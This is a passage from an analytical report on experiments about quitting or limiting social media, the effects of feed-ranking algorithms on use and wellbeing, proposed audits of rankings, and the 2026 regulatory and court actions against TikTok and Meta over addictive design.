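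Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, ran a much larger version before the 2020 presidential election. Meta recruited the participants and deactivated their accounts, but independent academics had the final say over the analysis and the text. The last survey was completed by 17,802 Facebook users and 13,480 Instagram users. About a quarter of the participants were offered $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest were offered $25 to stay off for only the first week, so the result measures the effect of five extra weeks off.

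Leaving Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the many other outcomes they had tested. On the original five-step scale, the average change across both platforms and all three feelings was 0.038 of a step, equivalent to about four people in a hundred saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Psychological interventions such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness improve wellbeing by 0.27 standard deviations on average, so the improvement from leaving Facebook was about 22% as large, and the improvement from leaving Instagram about 15%.

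About a quarter of the participants let the researchers track their phones. People who left Facebook spent 37 minutes a day less on it, but their total time on apps fell by only 9 minutes. Those who left Instagram spent 20 minutes a day less on it and, as far as the researchers could tell, put all of that time into other apps. These results differ from those of the 2018 study, whose participants may have overestimated how much time they spent offline.

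These trials also bear on whether high use is evidence of harm. If harm rose steadily with hours of use, the heaviest users should have gained the most from leaving, because they gave up the most hours. The gain did not differ reliably between people with above-median and below-median use in either study. The 2020 study is the better test because Meta had records of how much people used each platform, though it could still have missed a modest difference.

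### Blocking the phone's internet

Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025), in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention, mental health*, tested a much broader restriction. Over a month, two groups totalling 467 iPhone users took turns blocking mobile internet for two weeks, but could still call and text. In the group that went first, average screen time fell from 314 to 161 minutes a day, then rose to 265 after the block ended. Mental health, wellbeing and performance on a test of sustained attention improved. According to Healio's *Blocking internet on mobile devices improves well-being, mental health* (2025), people also spent more time socialising in person.

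The effect on symptoms of depression was 0.56, which Castelo and colleagues describe as larger than the average effect of antidepressants. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.09 for Facebook, because it is a dz, which divides the average change by how much the changes vary from person to person. The Facebook figure divides the effect by how much people's scores vary. If scores before and after the block correlated at 0.8, a dz of 0.56 would be about 0.35 in the units used for Facebook (0.56 × √(2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.35), which is still several times the effect of leaving Facebook.

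But only 57% of participants installed the blocking app and a quarter lasted the full two weeks, according to the McCombs School of Business' *To Be Happier, Take a Vacation … From Your Smartphone*. The writer Pamela Ferdinand reports that, before the study began, those who managed at least ten days already had better mental health and attention than the others. People who complied only partly also improved, but by less. This could mean that a longer block helps more, or that people whose lives are already going well find it easier to stay offline.

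### Gentler limits and younger users

Wellspent is an iPhone app that shows a full-screen reminder when someone passes a limit they have set, then lets them continue. Mertens, Brockmeier and colleagues tested it on 70 adults for three weeks in *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App* (2026). Half of the adults used the reminders in the second week and could keep them for the third. This group's time on the app they found most problematic fell by about 29 minutes a day compared with the control group, though only 45 people supplied the screen-time data.

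The researchers also used a version of the Bergen scale that covered the past seven days instead of the usual year. On its scale from 1 to 5, scores fell by 0.27 points compared with the control group, about a third of a standard deviation. The result was borderline statistically significant, and Mertens and colleagues do not treat it as reliable. An earlier paper on the same trial reported no significant effect on overall wellbeing, mood or stress, although stress did fall among people who began with high levels of problematic smartphone use.

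The Wellspent trial, with 35 people in each group, was too small to settle whether the reminders improve wellbeing. It could easily have missed a benefit as large as that of leaving Facebook, which is 0.09 standard deviations. A simple comparison of two groups needs about 1,900 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

There is very little experimental evidence on adolescents. *Limiting Social Media Use Decreases Depression, Anxiety, and Fear of Missing Out* (2025) reports on 220 people aged 17 to 25 with emotional distress. Those who limited social media to an hour a day for three weeks had less depression and anxiety and slept better than those who carried on as usual. The UK government's *Social media intervention research 2026* (2026) is a small qualitative study of 13- to 17-year-olds' experiences of restricted use, and was not designed to measure effects.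 Some were limited to 15 minutes a day, some had a curfew from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m., and others removed the apps altogether. A randomised trial of the curfew would be especially useful for judging cases like Ines's.

### Why the pooled results disagree

Meta-analyses of these trials mostly report larger benefits than the 2020 study. *The effects of social media restriction* (Burnell, Meter and colleagues, 2025) pooled 32 trials with 5,544 participants and found improvements of 0.19 standard deviations in depression, 0.28 in anxiety and 0.22 in wellbeing. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) pooled ten trials and found an improvement of 0.25 in depression. However, an earlier meta-analysis of 27 studies by the psychologist Chris Ferguson found an average effect of 0.088, which was not statistically different from zero.

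Part of the disagreement comes from small trials, whose results vary a lot by chance. When Allcott and colleagues compared their 2020 results with earlier experiments, the estimates ranged from 0.02 in a trial of 151 people to 0.47 in one of 140. The seven earlier trials averaged 0.11, with more weight given to the more precise ones. Journals may also be more likely to publish striking results, although May and colleagues adjusted their estimate for this.

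The length of a trial may also matter. Thrul, Devkota and colleagues reanalysed Ferguson's data to test this in *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits*. In *Social media is harming adolescents*, Haidt and Rausch (2026) report that in such a reanalysis, trials of less than a week made people feel worse (−0.175) and longer ones made them feel better (0.156). They attribute the early dip to mild withdrawal, such as irritability and craving.

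This is plausible, since a two-day trial might measure little except the restlessness of breaking a habit. But trial lengths were not assigned at random, so short trials may differ from long ones in other ways. In the 2018 experiment, people answered daily text messages about their mood, and the estimated benefit of leaving Facebook was, if anything, largest in the first week. A bad first week is therefore probably not typical, though a rough first day or two could still be common.

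The choice of estimate matters greatly for policy. Haidt and Rausch, who say they are arguing the case for the prosecution, apply the 0.22 for wellbeing to a scale on which the average is 51, the standard deviation is 7 and a score below 41 suggests depression. If scores follow a bell curve, about 7.7% of people score below 41. Raising everyone's score by 0.22 standard deviations cuts this to about 5.0%, a fall of roughly a third. Using the 0.06 from the 2020 Facebook trial cuts it only to 6.8%, a fall of about a tenth. Both calculations assume that everyone gains equally. Haidt and Rausch are writing about adolescents, but the trials that Burnell and colleagues pooled involved college students and other adults, with an average age of 23.

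### Expecting to feel better

Drug trials can give the control group a dummy pill, but people asked to quit Facebook for a month know that they have quit. Those who believe social media is bad for them may feel better simply because they expect to. Participants may also give the answers they think the researchers want.

In 2018, Allcott and colleagues tested whether participants were just trying to please the researchers by asking them whether the researchers had an agenda. In both groups, 62% thought there was no agenda or weren't sure. The effects were also similar among those who thought the researchers wanted to show that Facebook was bad for people. This is good evidence that participants weren't just trying to please the researchers, but it doesn't rule out that the effects came from participants sincerely expecting to feel better.

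When people reported by text message how they felt at that moment, the effects were only 0.01 to 0.06 standard deviations, and none were statistically significant. When people looked back over four weeks, the effects on happiness and life satisfaction were 0.08 and 0.12 standard deviations. Expectations could explain this difference if they affect people's memory of a month more than their mood on a particular afternoon, but the difference may also be due to chance.

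Researchers could test how much expectations affect the results by telling some participants that a break usually helps and others that it usually makes people feel cut off. If the benefits depended heavily on which message people heard, much of the effect would come from belief. An attention test like the one Castelo and colleagues used is less open to the influence of expectations than a question about mood, though people who expect to do well may try harder.

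### Opposite effects in different people

One participant in the 2018 experiment described being "way less stressed" without Facebook. Another, who spent a lot of time alone and used the site to be sociable, felt "very cut off from people that I like". The trial's average gain of 0.09 standard deviations could combine large gains for some people with losses for others. For example, if 60% of people gained 0.35 standard deviations and 40% lost 0.30, the average gain would be 0.21 − 0.12 = 0.09. In that case, it would be a mistake to tell everyone to quit or to say that quitting hardly matters for anyone.

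Researchers can check whether the effects differ between groups of people. In the 2018 study, leaving Facebook helped people less if they were already happy or had a busy social life offline. The larger 2020 study found no reliable difference by initial emotional state. In that study, leaving Instagram improved the emotional state of women aged 18 to 24 by 0.111 standard deviations, more than twice the estimate for any other group, while leaving Facebook helped people over 35 most. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, so another trial should test them before anyone relies on them.

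The averages may also be weak evidence about people with problematic use. The large trials recruited ordinary users who would leave for a fairly modest payment. The 2018 comparison excluded the 39% who wanted $102 or more, and someone who has reinstalled an app four times might well have been among them. Ruth would probably lose an enjoyable afternoon by leaving, while Daniel might use the time to put up his shelves.

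### Project Mercury

Meta ran its own deactivation study, code-named Project Mercury, with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020. It became public in November 2025 through court filings in a lawsuit by US school districts. The internal finding mentioned earlier, that people felt less depressed and anxious after a week without Facebook, came from this study. They also felt less lonely and compared themselves less with others, according to internal documents quoted in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025).

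The filing alleges that Meta then stopped further work instead of publishing the results, and said internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the results. One employee insisted that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. According to Haidt and Rausch, another warned that keeping quiet would resemble the tobacco industry's silence about cigarettes.

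According to The National's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025), Meta has replied that it stopped the study because its method was flawed. Meta spokesman Andy Stone, quoted by the news site Legal Reader, described Mercury as a pilot to find out whether a study could overcome expectation effects, and said that it had failed to do so.

The reply raises a real problem, but expectation effects influence every deactivation trial to some degree, and Meta took part in the large election study the same year. That study reduced the problem by having the control group leave for a week too, and it still found a small benefit from leaving Facebook. Mercury points in the same direction as the published evidence, but it is more important as evidence of what Meta knew and chose not to publish than as a measure of how much Facebook affects people.

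### Leaving alone and leaving together

People often demand a lot of money to give up a service that seems to make them slightly less happy. In 2018, people wanted an average of $180 to leave Facebook for four weeks. Across 172 million US users, that comes to $31 billion, which economists would normally count as Facebook's benefit to its users. Yet about 80% of those who left for the four weeks thought it had been good for them. Afterwards, they asked for up to 14% less to stay away for another four weeks, so part of the original price may have come from habit or a wrong guess about life without Facebook.

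One explanation is that people want things from Facebook that don't make them happier, such as news. Another is that people lose out by leaving mainly because everyone else stays. Haidt and Rausch describe a 2023 study of US college students by the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues. The students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for a month and $47 to give up Instagram. When the researchers asked about leaving together with most other students on campus, the average fell below zero, meaning that students would pay for everyone to leave.

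These answers are consistent. Suppose a month has the following value to one student, compared with a month in which nobody uses the app:

| Situation | Value to the student |
|---|---|
| She and everyone else use the app | −$10 |
| Everyone else uses it and she doesn't | −$69 |
| Nobody uses it | $0 |

If she alone left the app, she would go from −$10 to −$69, so she would want $59 to leave. If everyone left, she would go from −$10 to $0, so she would pay up to $10 for that. An economist who knew only the $59 figure would conclude that the app benefits her by that much a month, although she would be $10 better off if it didn't exist. Bursztyn and colleagues call such a product a trap.

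Only a third of active TikTok users in the study said they would prefer a world without the app, so views probably varied widely around the negative average. The students were answering about their own campus, and answers might differ for an app that people use mainly to watch strangers.

Deactivation experiments compare the first two rows of the table, because each participant leaves while nearly all their friends stay. A rule that applied to a whole school would move students from the first row to the third. Haidt and Rausch expect leaving together to bring larger benefits than leaving alone, which makes sense for anyone whose main fear is missing out. The advantage is less clear for someone like the anxious sixteen-year-old in the online theatre group, who would lose the group whether or not her classmates left too. To test this, researchers would need to assign whole schools or friendship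 groups at random.

### Everything on the platform at once

Deactivation experiments can't separate the effect of the ranking from that of the rest of the platform, because someone who leaves Instagram also loses their friends' posts, the notifications and the advertisements. If messaging friends does them good while the recommended videos do harm, as may be the case, the experiment would measure only the net effect. Blocking mobile internet combines even more effects, since it also removes the news, work email and every other app that needs a connection.

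The ranking's contribution is even harder to isolate because people who leave one app often use others instead. Suppose Instagram lowers someone's wellbeing by 0.10 standard deviations, and the apps they use instead lower it by 0.06. The trial would show a gain of only 0.04, close to the actual result in 2020. It would show the same gain if Instagram lowered wellbeing by 0.04 and the other apps had no effect. Many of these other apps, such as TikTok and YouTube, also have ranked feeds, so a small gain from leaving one platform is weak evidence that ranking is harmless.

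Evidence also suggests that a social network can affect mental health without a ranked feed. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin studied Facebook's gradual rollout to US colleges in 2004 and 2005, and estimated that it worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Allcott and colleagues point out that Facebook had no news feed at the time. Students could still look up their classmates' profiles and compare themselves with those classmates. To isolate the effect of ranking, researchers have to leave people on the platform and change how it selects and orders the posts they see.

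## Isolating the recommender's contribution

To apply the earlier counterfactual tests to a ranking, researchers assign different rankings at random to large groups of people and leave autoplay, notifications and the rest of the app as they are. The difference between the groups' averages is an estimate of the

average effect of the ranking = E[Y(R) − Y(R₀)].

R is the current ranking and R₀ is an alternative. Y(R) is the outcome a person would have with ranking R, and E is the average over all users. Y can be minutes of use a day, the self-control gap or a measure of wellbeing. Each outcome needs its own estimate, because a ranking could add an hour to people's daily use without lowering their wellbeing.

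### The choice of alternative

The answer depends heavily on R₀. Suppose researchers try four feeds on similar groups of people, who also rate their evenings from 0 to 10 (all the numbers are invented):

| Feed | Minutes a day | Rating of the evening |
|---|---|---|
| Current engagement ranking | 60 | 6.0 |
| Newest posts first, from followed accounts | 48 | 5.9 |
| The same candidates in random order | 30 | 5.0 |
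| Ranked by what users say is worth their time | 55 | 6.3 |

The current ranking adds 12 minutes compared with the chronological feed, 30 compared with the random one and 5 compared with the survey-based one. It makes people's evenings one point better than the random feed does, but 0.3 points worse than the survey-based feed does. A company and its critics could therefore both quote this trial accurately and still disagree about whether the ranking does harm, because they could compare it with different feeds.

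A random feed shows how much ranking of any kind contributes, but hardly anyone would want to use it. A chronological feed is a real product, but it usually changes the pool of posts as well as their order, and where people mostly watch strangers, this makes it almost a different app. The survey-based feed keeps the personalisation and changes only what it optimises for, so it is the best test of whether optimising for engagement is the problem.

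### Separating the ranking from autoplay and scrolling

Researchers can separate the ranking from the features around it by randomising each one independently, which is called a factorial design. The simplest version has two rankings, each with autoplay on or off, and so four groups. Their average minutes a day might be:

| | Autoplay on | Autoplay off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement ranking | 90 | 70 |
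| Alternative ranking | 75 | 65 |

The engagement ranking adds 15 minutes when autoplay is on but only 5 when it is off, perhaps because people are more likely to keep watching a well-chosen video if it has already started. A trial that changed both features at once would measure a difference of 25 minutes but could not show how much each feature contributed.

Adding infinite scroll and notifications makes sixteen groups, but every participant counts in every comparison. With 16,000 people, researchers can compare the 8,000 who have autoplay with the 8,000 who don't, and then divide the same 16,000 by ranking. Finding out whether two features strengthen each other takes about four times as many people for the same precision. Some platforms use the ranking system to choose notifications, so researchers also have to state in advance whether R₀ applies to them.

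### Chronological feeds

The best-known experiments use a chronological feed as R₀. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a random sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which grew out of a one-day workshop of platform staff and academics, reports that time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. It also reports that Twitter users whom the company had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users.

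Ranking clearly increases use, but these experiments don't isolate the effect of engagement optimisation. The companies' normal rankings also include terms for quality, and their chronological feeds usually keep some filters. In the 2020 experiment, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram when people switched to the chronological feed. Some of these people may have spent less time on the platforms because their feeds had got worse.

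Guess and colleagues' main outcomes were political. They found no significant change in polarisation or political knowledge, but these outcomes have little to do with whether people could stop scrolling when they meant to.

An experiment on X suggests that switching an algorithmic feed off doesn't simply undo the effects of switching it on. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) moved some users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one and others the opposite way. The trial involved nearly 5,000 US users and lasted seven weeks (Science Media Centre Spain, 2026). Switching the algorithm on increased engagement and moved people's political views to the right, but switching it off did not move them back. Nature Asia (2026) reports that people on the algorithmic feed had become more likely to follow conservative activists. A user who later switches to the chronological feed still follows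 those accounts and sees their posts.

Something similar could easily happen with problematic use. If three years of using a ranked feed have strengthened Daniel's habit of opening the app, seven weeks with a different ranking may not weaken it much. A small effect from switching the ranking off would be weak evidence that the ranking played no part in forming the habit. Comparing new users, who have no history with either feed, would test that better.

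### What the ranking selects and what users say they want

A company could also ask people which posts they want. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users in February 2023. One set was the first ten tweets that the engagement-based ranking would have shown them, and the other was the ten newest from accounts they followed. The users then answered questions about each tweet, with the two sets mixed together, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

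Tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement-based ranking expressed more anger than the newest tweets (0.47 standard deviations, SD) and more hostility to the reader's political opponents (0.24 SD). They also made readers angrier (0.27 SD) and slightly happier (0.12 SD). Users said they wanted the ranked tweets slightly more than the newest ones overall (0.06 SD), but wanted the ranked political tweets less than the newest political tweets (−0.18 SD).

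Milli and colleagues then re-sorted each user's twenty or so tweets by that user's own answers and kept the top ten. This feed had less anger and partisanship, mainly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side. People may sincerely want to see fewer of their opponents' opinions, so giving them what they ask for also has drawbacks.

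Nobody used the re-sorted feed, and each user rated the original tweets at a single point in time. The study is good evidence that engagement and stated preference lead to different selections. It did not measure whether people would spend less time on the preferred selection, find it easier to stop or feel better afterwards.

### Ranking by survey answers

Several platforms already use surveys in ranking. They ask a small random sample of users about particular posts, for example "Is this post worth your time?", and train a model on the answers to predict how other users would answer about other posts. They then add the prediction to the ranking formula as another weighted term.

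Five of the seven platforms at the workshop said they used such surveys. Some reported that predicted survey answers were associated with better long-term retention, though Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence for this. In a 15-day Facebook test in 2020, adding predicted "worth your time" answers to the ranking of political posts cut views of misinformation by 12%.

Platforms get few answers from users because they can interrupt people only so often and many ignore the question. People who do answer may also differ from those who don't. Controls for adjusting the feed have a similar problem. On most platforms only a few per cent of users use them, but the rest aren't necessarily content. According to an internal Meta document, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on themselves, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

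The answers may also be idealised, and small changes in wording can change them. Workshop participants had found significant differences between asking whether a post makes someone angry and asking whether it would make people angry. They also struggled to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, perhaps because "worth your time" is a low bar. One YouTube survey dealt with this by offering mostly superlatives, up to "absolutely outstanding". A company can also choose a question because it produces the result the company wants. Former Facebook employees have said that the company settled on asking whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. Facebook may have had good reasons for wanting less misinformation, but users who answered that question were not saying what they wanted in their own feeds.

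Prediction error may be the most serious limitation. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If both follow bell curves, the tenth of posts with the highest predictions would get actual answers about 0.35 standard deviations better than average, compared with 1.75 under perfect prediction. A feed built this way would be an improvement but would only loosely reflect what people would say. Several platforms also found that the same model predicted answers better on some subjects than on others, so a feed could match someone's taste in posts about cats but not about politics.

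### Six months with five other rankings

Outside researchers can test rankings that no platform offers. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, using a browser extension that intercepted posts before they reached the user's screen and could reorder them, remove some or add others. They randomly assigned 9,386 US adults either to the platforms' own rankings or to one of five alternatives, each applied to their feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit at once. The trial ran from September 2024 to February 2025. Every group, including the control group, had the same added delay, so that a slower feed could not explain the results.

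The alternatives were meant to reduce political hostility. "Bridging" posts show qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, or appeal to both political sides. The table gives changes in use of the two most-used platforms, in minutes a day, then changes in two survey scores, in standard deviations. One survey covered experiences on the platforms, such as learning something useful or seeing something upsetting, and the other was a standard five-question measure of wellbeing. Results in brackets were not statistically significant at the 5% level.

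| Alternative ranking | Facebook | X | Experiences | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise bridging posts | (−0.30) | (+0.15) | (−0.025) | (−0.006) |
| Raise bridging posts, lower toxic ones | −0.37 | +0.48 | (−0.016) | (+0.003) |
| Add posts that challenge political stereotypes | −0.46 | +0.36 | −0.064 | (+0.013) |
| Add news from reliable sources | −0.38 | (+0.19) | −0.068 | (−0.016) |
| Swap in political posts that both parties would value | (+0.06) | −0.51 | (−0.010) | (−0.013) |

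Across all five rankings, Stray and colleagues report an average of 0.37 minutes less on Facebook and 0.32 minutes more on X. These averages may be unreliable, because the paper gives exactly the same figures for the two rankings that only reorder posts. A simple average of the five rankings' results would be about 0.29 minutes less on Facebook and 0.13 minutes more on X.

The ranking that challenged stereotypes cut Facebook use by about 8% and raised X use by about 12%, while people reported worse experiences. These changes are small in absolute terms because participants spent only about five and a half minutes a day on Facebook and three on X on their computers. The same ranking change moved time spent in opposite directions on the two platforms, so time spent can't be a reliable sign of how users experienced the change.

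None of the five rankings measurably affected wellbeing. The pooled estimate was −0.003 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.04 to +0.03. But the extension didn't work on phones, where most social media use takes place, so someone could spend eight minutes a day with the new ranking and two hours with the old one. The trial also didn't measure self-control or change the rest of the interface. It is decent evidence that modest changes to a desktop feed don't alter general wellbeing much, but it provides little evidence about people like Daniel or Ines.

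### A sleep reminder that increased late-night use

Changes to a feed that are meant to help users can also have the opposite effect. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, analysed a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users. The platform recruited 28 celebrities to record friendly clips, mostly under thirty seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep.

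The experiment ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022. The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to the treatment group. When a user in this group opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the system added a fixed bonus to the ranking score of every reminder clip, which made a clip more likely to appear but didn't guarantee it. The bonus stopped once the user had been shown a reminder clip. A typical user gets about 400 videos a day, so the campaign directly changed at most one recommendation in 400.

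Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 people from the treatment group with 100,000 from the control group. About 18% of the treatment group received a reminder, against 2% of the control group. During the campaign week, the treatment group used the app 14.75% more than the control group between 1 and 5 a.m. and 2.18% more overall. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks after the campaign. Total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks before the difference faded.

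The researchers attribute this to what the recommender learned from the campaign. Suppose the system puts the chance that Ines will finish a celebrity clip at 5%, when it is really 30%. It rarely shows her one, so it gets almost no evidence to correct its estimate. Then the bonus puts a celebrity's sleep reminder in her feed at one in the morning, and she watches it to the end. Although the message was to go to bed, the system records that she watched a celebrity and raises its estimate. The next night, her feed has more clips that she finds hard to leave.

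Several results fit this account. The effect continued after the bonus ended. It was absent among people who never opened the app in the small hours, and it didn't extend to live streams, which the feed ranking doesn't control. Recommendations also shifted towards games, anime and sport and away from news, books and farming. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the experiment tended to gain the most.

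The explanation is still an inference, because the researchers did not observe the model updating. Games gained nearly 4%, while celebrity entertainment gained only 1.5% during the campaign and 0.6% afterwards, which is odd if the system had mainly learned that people liked celebrity content. If people watch more games late at night, staying up later would change the mix of what they watch even if the system learned nothing new. A few late nights could also have started a habit that outlasted the campaign. The effect is also surprisingly large for one short clip. If the whole difference came from people who saw a reminder because of the campaign, their late-night use rose by about 93%.

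Because assignment was random, the evidence that the updated feed increased use is much stronger than the evidence for why it did. Luo and colleagues think it matched people's tastes better. That may be so, but a better match doesn't obviously benefit people if it keeps them up when they need to sleep. The study measured neither sleep nor wellbeing, so whether the increase in use did harm is unknown.

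### Why short tests mislead

Companies typically test a change for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. A one-week test of the sleep reminders would have revealed the rise in late-night use if the team had measured that use. A team that counted only how many people watched the reminders would have reported a success. Even a team that measured use could not have known after a week that the effect would continue for two months without the campaign.

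The effects of other changes have reversed over time. Cunningham and colleagues report that when YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered and begun to rise after three months. Facebook gave some users a feed with fewer quality controls, and they were more active than other users after one month but less active after two years. Both examples concern engagement, and effects on wellbeing could follow a different pattern.

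If treated and control users share one recommender, what the system learns from the treated group can also change the control group's feed, which makes the groups more alike and hides part of the effect. A trial that changes only some people's feeds also can't show what would happen if everyone's changed. Creators would start making whatever the new ranking rewarded, so a ranking that looked harmless in a small trial might be harmful once the content on the platform changed.

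### Whether less use just means a worse product

A company can object that almost any change to a good product will make people use it less. If a restaurant hires a worse cook and customers start leaving earlier, that doesn't mean the old cook was exploiting them. On this view, the 20% fall in time on Facebook shows only that people liked the ranked feed better.

The objection is right about time spent. Suppose Daniel and Ruth both try an alternative ranking, and a researcher asks each of them beforehand how long they want to spend on it:

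| | Planned minutes | Actual minutes | Self-control gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel, current ranking | 30 | 180 | 150 |
| Daniel, alternative ranking | 30 | 90 | 60 |
| Ruth, current ranking | 180 | 180 | 0 |
| Ruth, alternative ranking | 60 | 60 | 0 |

Ruth's use falls by two hours and Daniel's by an hour and a half. Ruth has lost her furniture videos and would like them back. Daniel is now much closer to the half hour he wanted all along. Averaging their minutes would count her loss and his gain as the same thing.

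The gap isn't enough either, because a feed of nothing but advertisements would also close it. Researchers also need to know whether people are better off. If use and the gap both shrink and people sleep better or enjoy their evenings more, the old ranking was contributing to a problem. If use falls but the gap stays the same and people are less satisfied, the company can fairly argue that the alternative ranking is worse. Mixed results are likely, and interpreting them would require a judgement about how much enjoyment a given amount of control is worth.

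Cunningham and colleagues say that in trials, ranking changes typically move broad measures of wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major ranking change meant to favour "meaningful social interactions", and found no difference in general wellbeing between people who had the change and a group that had gone six months without it. These results are evidence against large average effects. But leaving Facebook altogether improved people's emotional state by only 0.06 standard deviations, so it would be surprising if reordering the posts did much more. The average may also hide larger effects on a minority.

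Narrower outcomes are more likely to show an effect. Platform staff at the workshop said they could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, but found it very hard to raise general wellbeing. For a feed, similarly narrow outcomes would be bedtime, missed homework and whether evenings went as planned.

### An audit of a ranking

To settle whether a ranking contributes to problematic use, an audit could compare the current ranking with a survey-based one that draws on the same candidates and keeps the same safety filters. It would test each ranking with two interfaces, the usual one and one in which autoplay is off and the feed stops after twenty posts until the user asks for more. This would require four groups of users, and a fifth group with a chronological feed would link the results to earlier experiments. Each group's ranking would learn only from that group's users, so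 that the groups don't influence one another. The current ranking would have to be retrained on a group of the same size, because otherwise it would have learned from far more data than the survey-based one.

The researchers would register measures of time, control and wellbeing in advance. Phone logs would record time spent, including late-night use and use of other apps. To measure control, participants would predict their use each week, say how much they wanted to use the feed, and report whether they had kept watching after deciding to stop. Wellbeing measures would cover sleep, work or study, mood at random moments and satisfaction with the feed. The results would count as evidence against the ranking only if control or daily functioning improved under the alternative without making people worse off in other ways.

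Six months is a sensible length for the experiment, after a two-week baseline. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a new ranking. Surveys at two weeks, three months and six months would show whether early effects fade or reverse. The researchers would keep recording use for eight weeks after everyone returned to the normal feed.

The four main groups need about 12,600 people in total to finish for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations. If only about half of participants complete a follow-up survey, as in the browser-extension trial, the audit needs to recruit about 24,000. At the rate in Facebook's own survey, about 740 of them would have problematic use and 390 of those would finish, too few to detect anything but a fairly large effect. The audit should therefore recruit several thousand more people with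 problematic use. It should also report results separately for adolescents, for people who often use the app after midnight and for those who had already tried to cut down. It should name these groups in advance so that nobody can pick out a striking one afterwards.

Most of this requires the company's cooperation. Auditors would need the power to assign feeds at random on phones, records of what each feed showed and when, the ranking weights and model versions, and a way to link these to survey answers with participants' consent. They would also need to hold the list of who was in which group and be free to publish whatever they found. Companies already run similar randomised tests. The Chinese platform ran its trial on a tenth of its users by adding one term to a formula, and Wang and colleagues measured sessions and time spent in a month-long test. The main additions would therefore be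 the questions about control and wellbeing. Without a company's cooperation, Stray and colleagues had to contact more than 250,000 people and spend over $400,000 on recruitment to get 9,386 desktop users.

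## How regulators and courts have judged addictive design

In 2026, the European Commission, juries in two US states and the attorneys general of 47 states dealt with claims that feeds promote compulsive use. They faced different legal questions, so a finding in one forum doesn't settle the matter in another.

| Forum | What it had to establish | Main evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | The company failed to assess or reduce a foreseeable risk to users' wellbeing | Risk reports, internal data, published research, interviews with experts | Preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta |
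| Los Angeles jury | The companies' negligence was a substantial factor in harming one woman | Testimony and argument over a five-week trial | $6 million; both companies appealed |
| States suing Meta in Oakland | Meta misled the public, acted unfairly or unlawfully collected children's data | About a week of testimony before the case settled | Up to $17.1 billion and new limits for teenagers |

### The duty to look for risks

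The Digital Services Act is the EU's main law on online platforms. Its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which include TikTok, Instagram and Facebook. At least once a year, each of these services must assess the "systemic risks" that arise from its design, including its recommender system. These include actual or foreseeable serious harm to people's physical and mental wellbeing. The company must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks.

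A company can therefore break this law by failing to check for risks, even if the Commission never proves that a particular person came to harm.

On 6 February 2026, the European Commission set out its case against TikTok in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026). It defines addictive design by four product features: infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender system. In the Commission's preliminary view, TikTok did not adequately assess how these features could harm users and disregarded important indicators of compulsive use, such as how much time minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it.

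That part of the finding requires only that a company with TikTok's data should have looked into night-time use, even if such use isn't harmful in itself. The Commission's position seems fairly strong here, because even a weak indicator is worth checking when the company already has the data.

The Commission makes a stronger claim about mitigation. In its view, TikTok's screen-time tools don't seem to work because people can easily dismiss them, and parental controls may not work because they take time and skill to set up. A tool that people can dismiss can still have an effect, as the Wellspent reminders did, but the people in that trial had volunteered for it, while TikTok's tools have to work for teenagers who haven't.

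The Commission reached much the same conclusions about Meta on 10 July. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), Meta disregarded information about minors' use at night and about how optimising formats such as reels and stories could lead to excessive or compulsive use. Some of Meta's time-management tools are on by default for teenagers, but the Commission found these easy to dismiss too. It also gave little weight to the tips and links on Meta's separate "safety centre" page.

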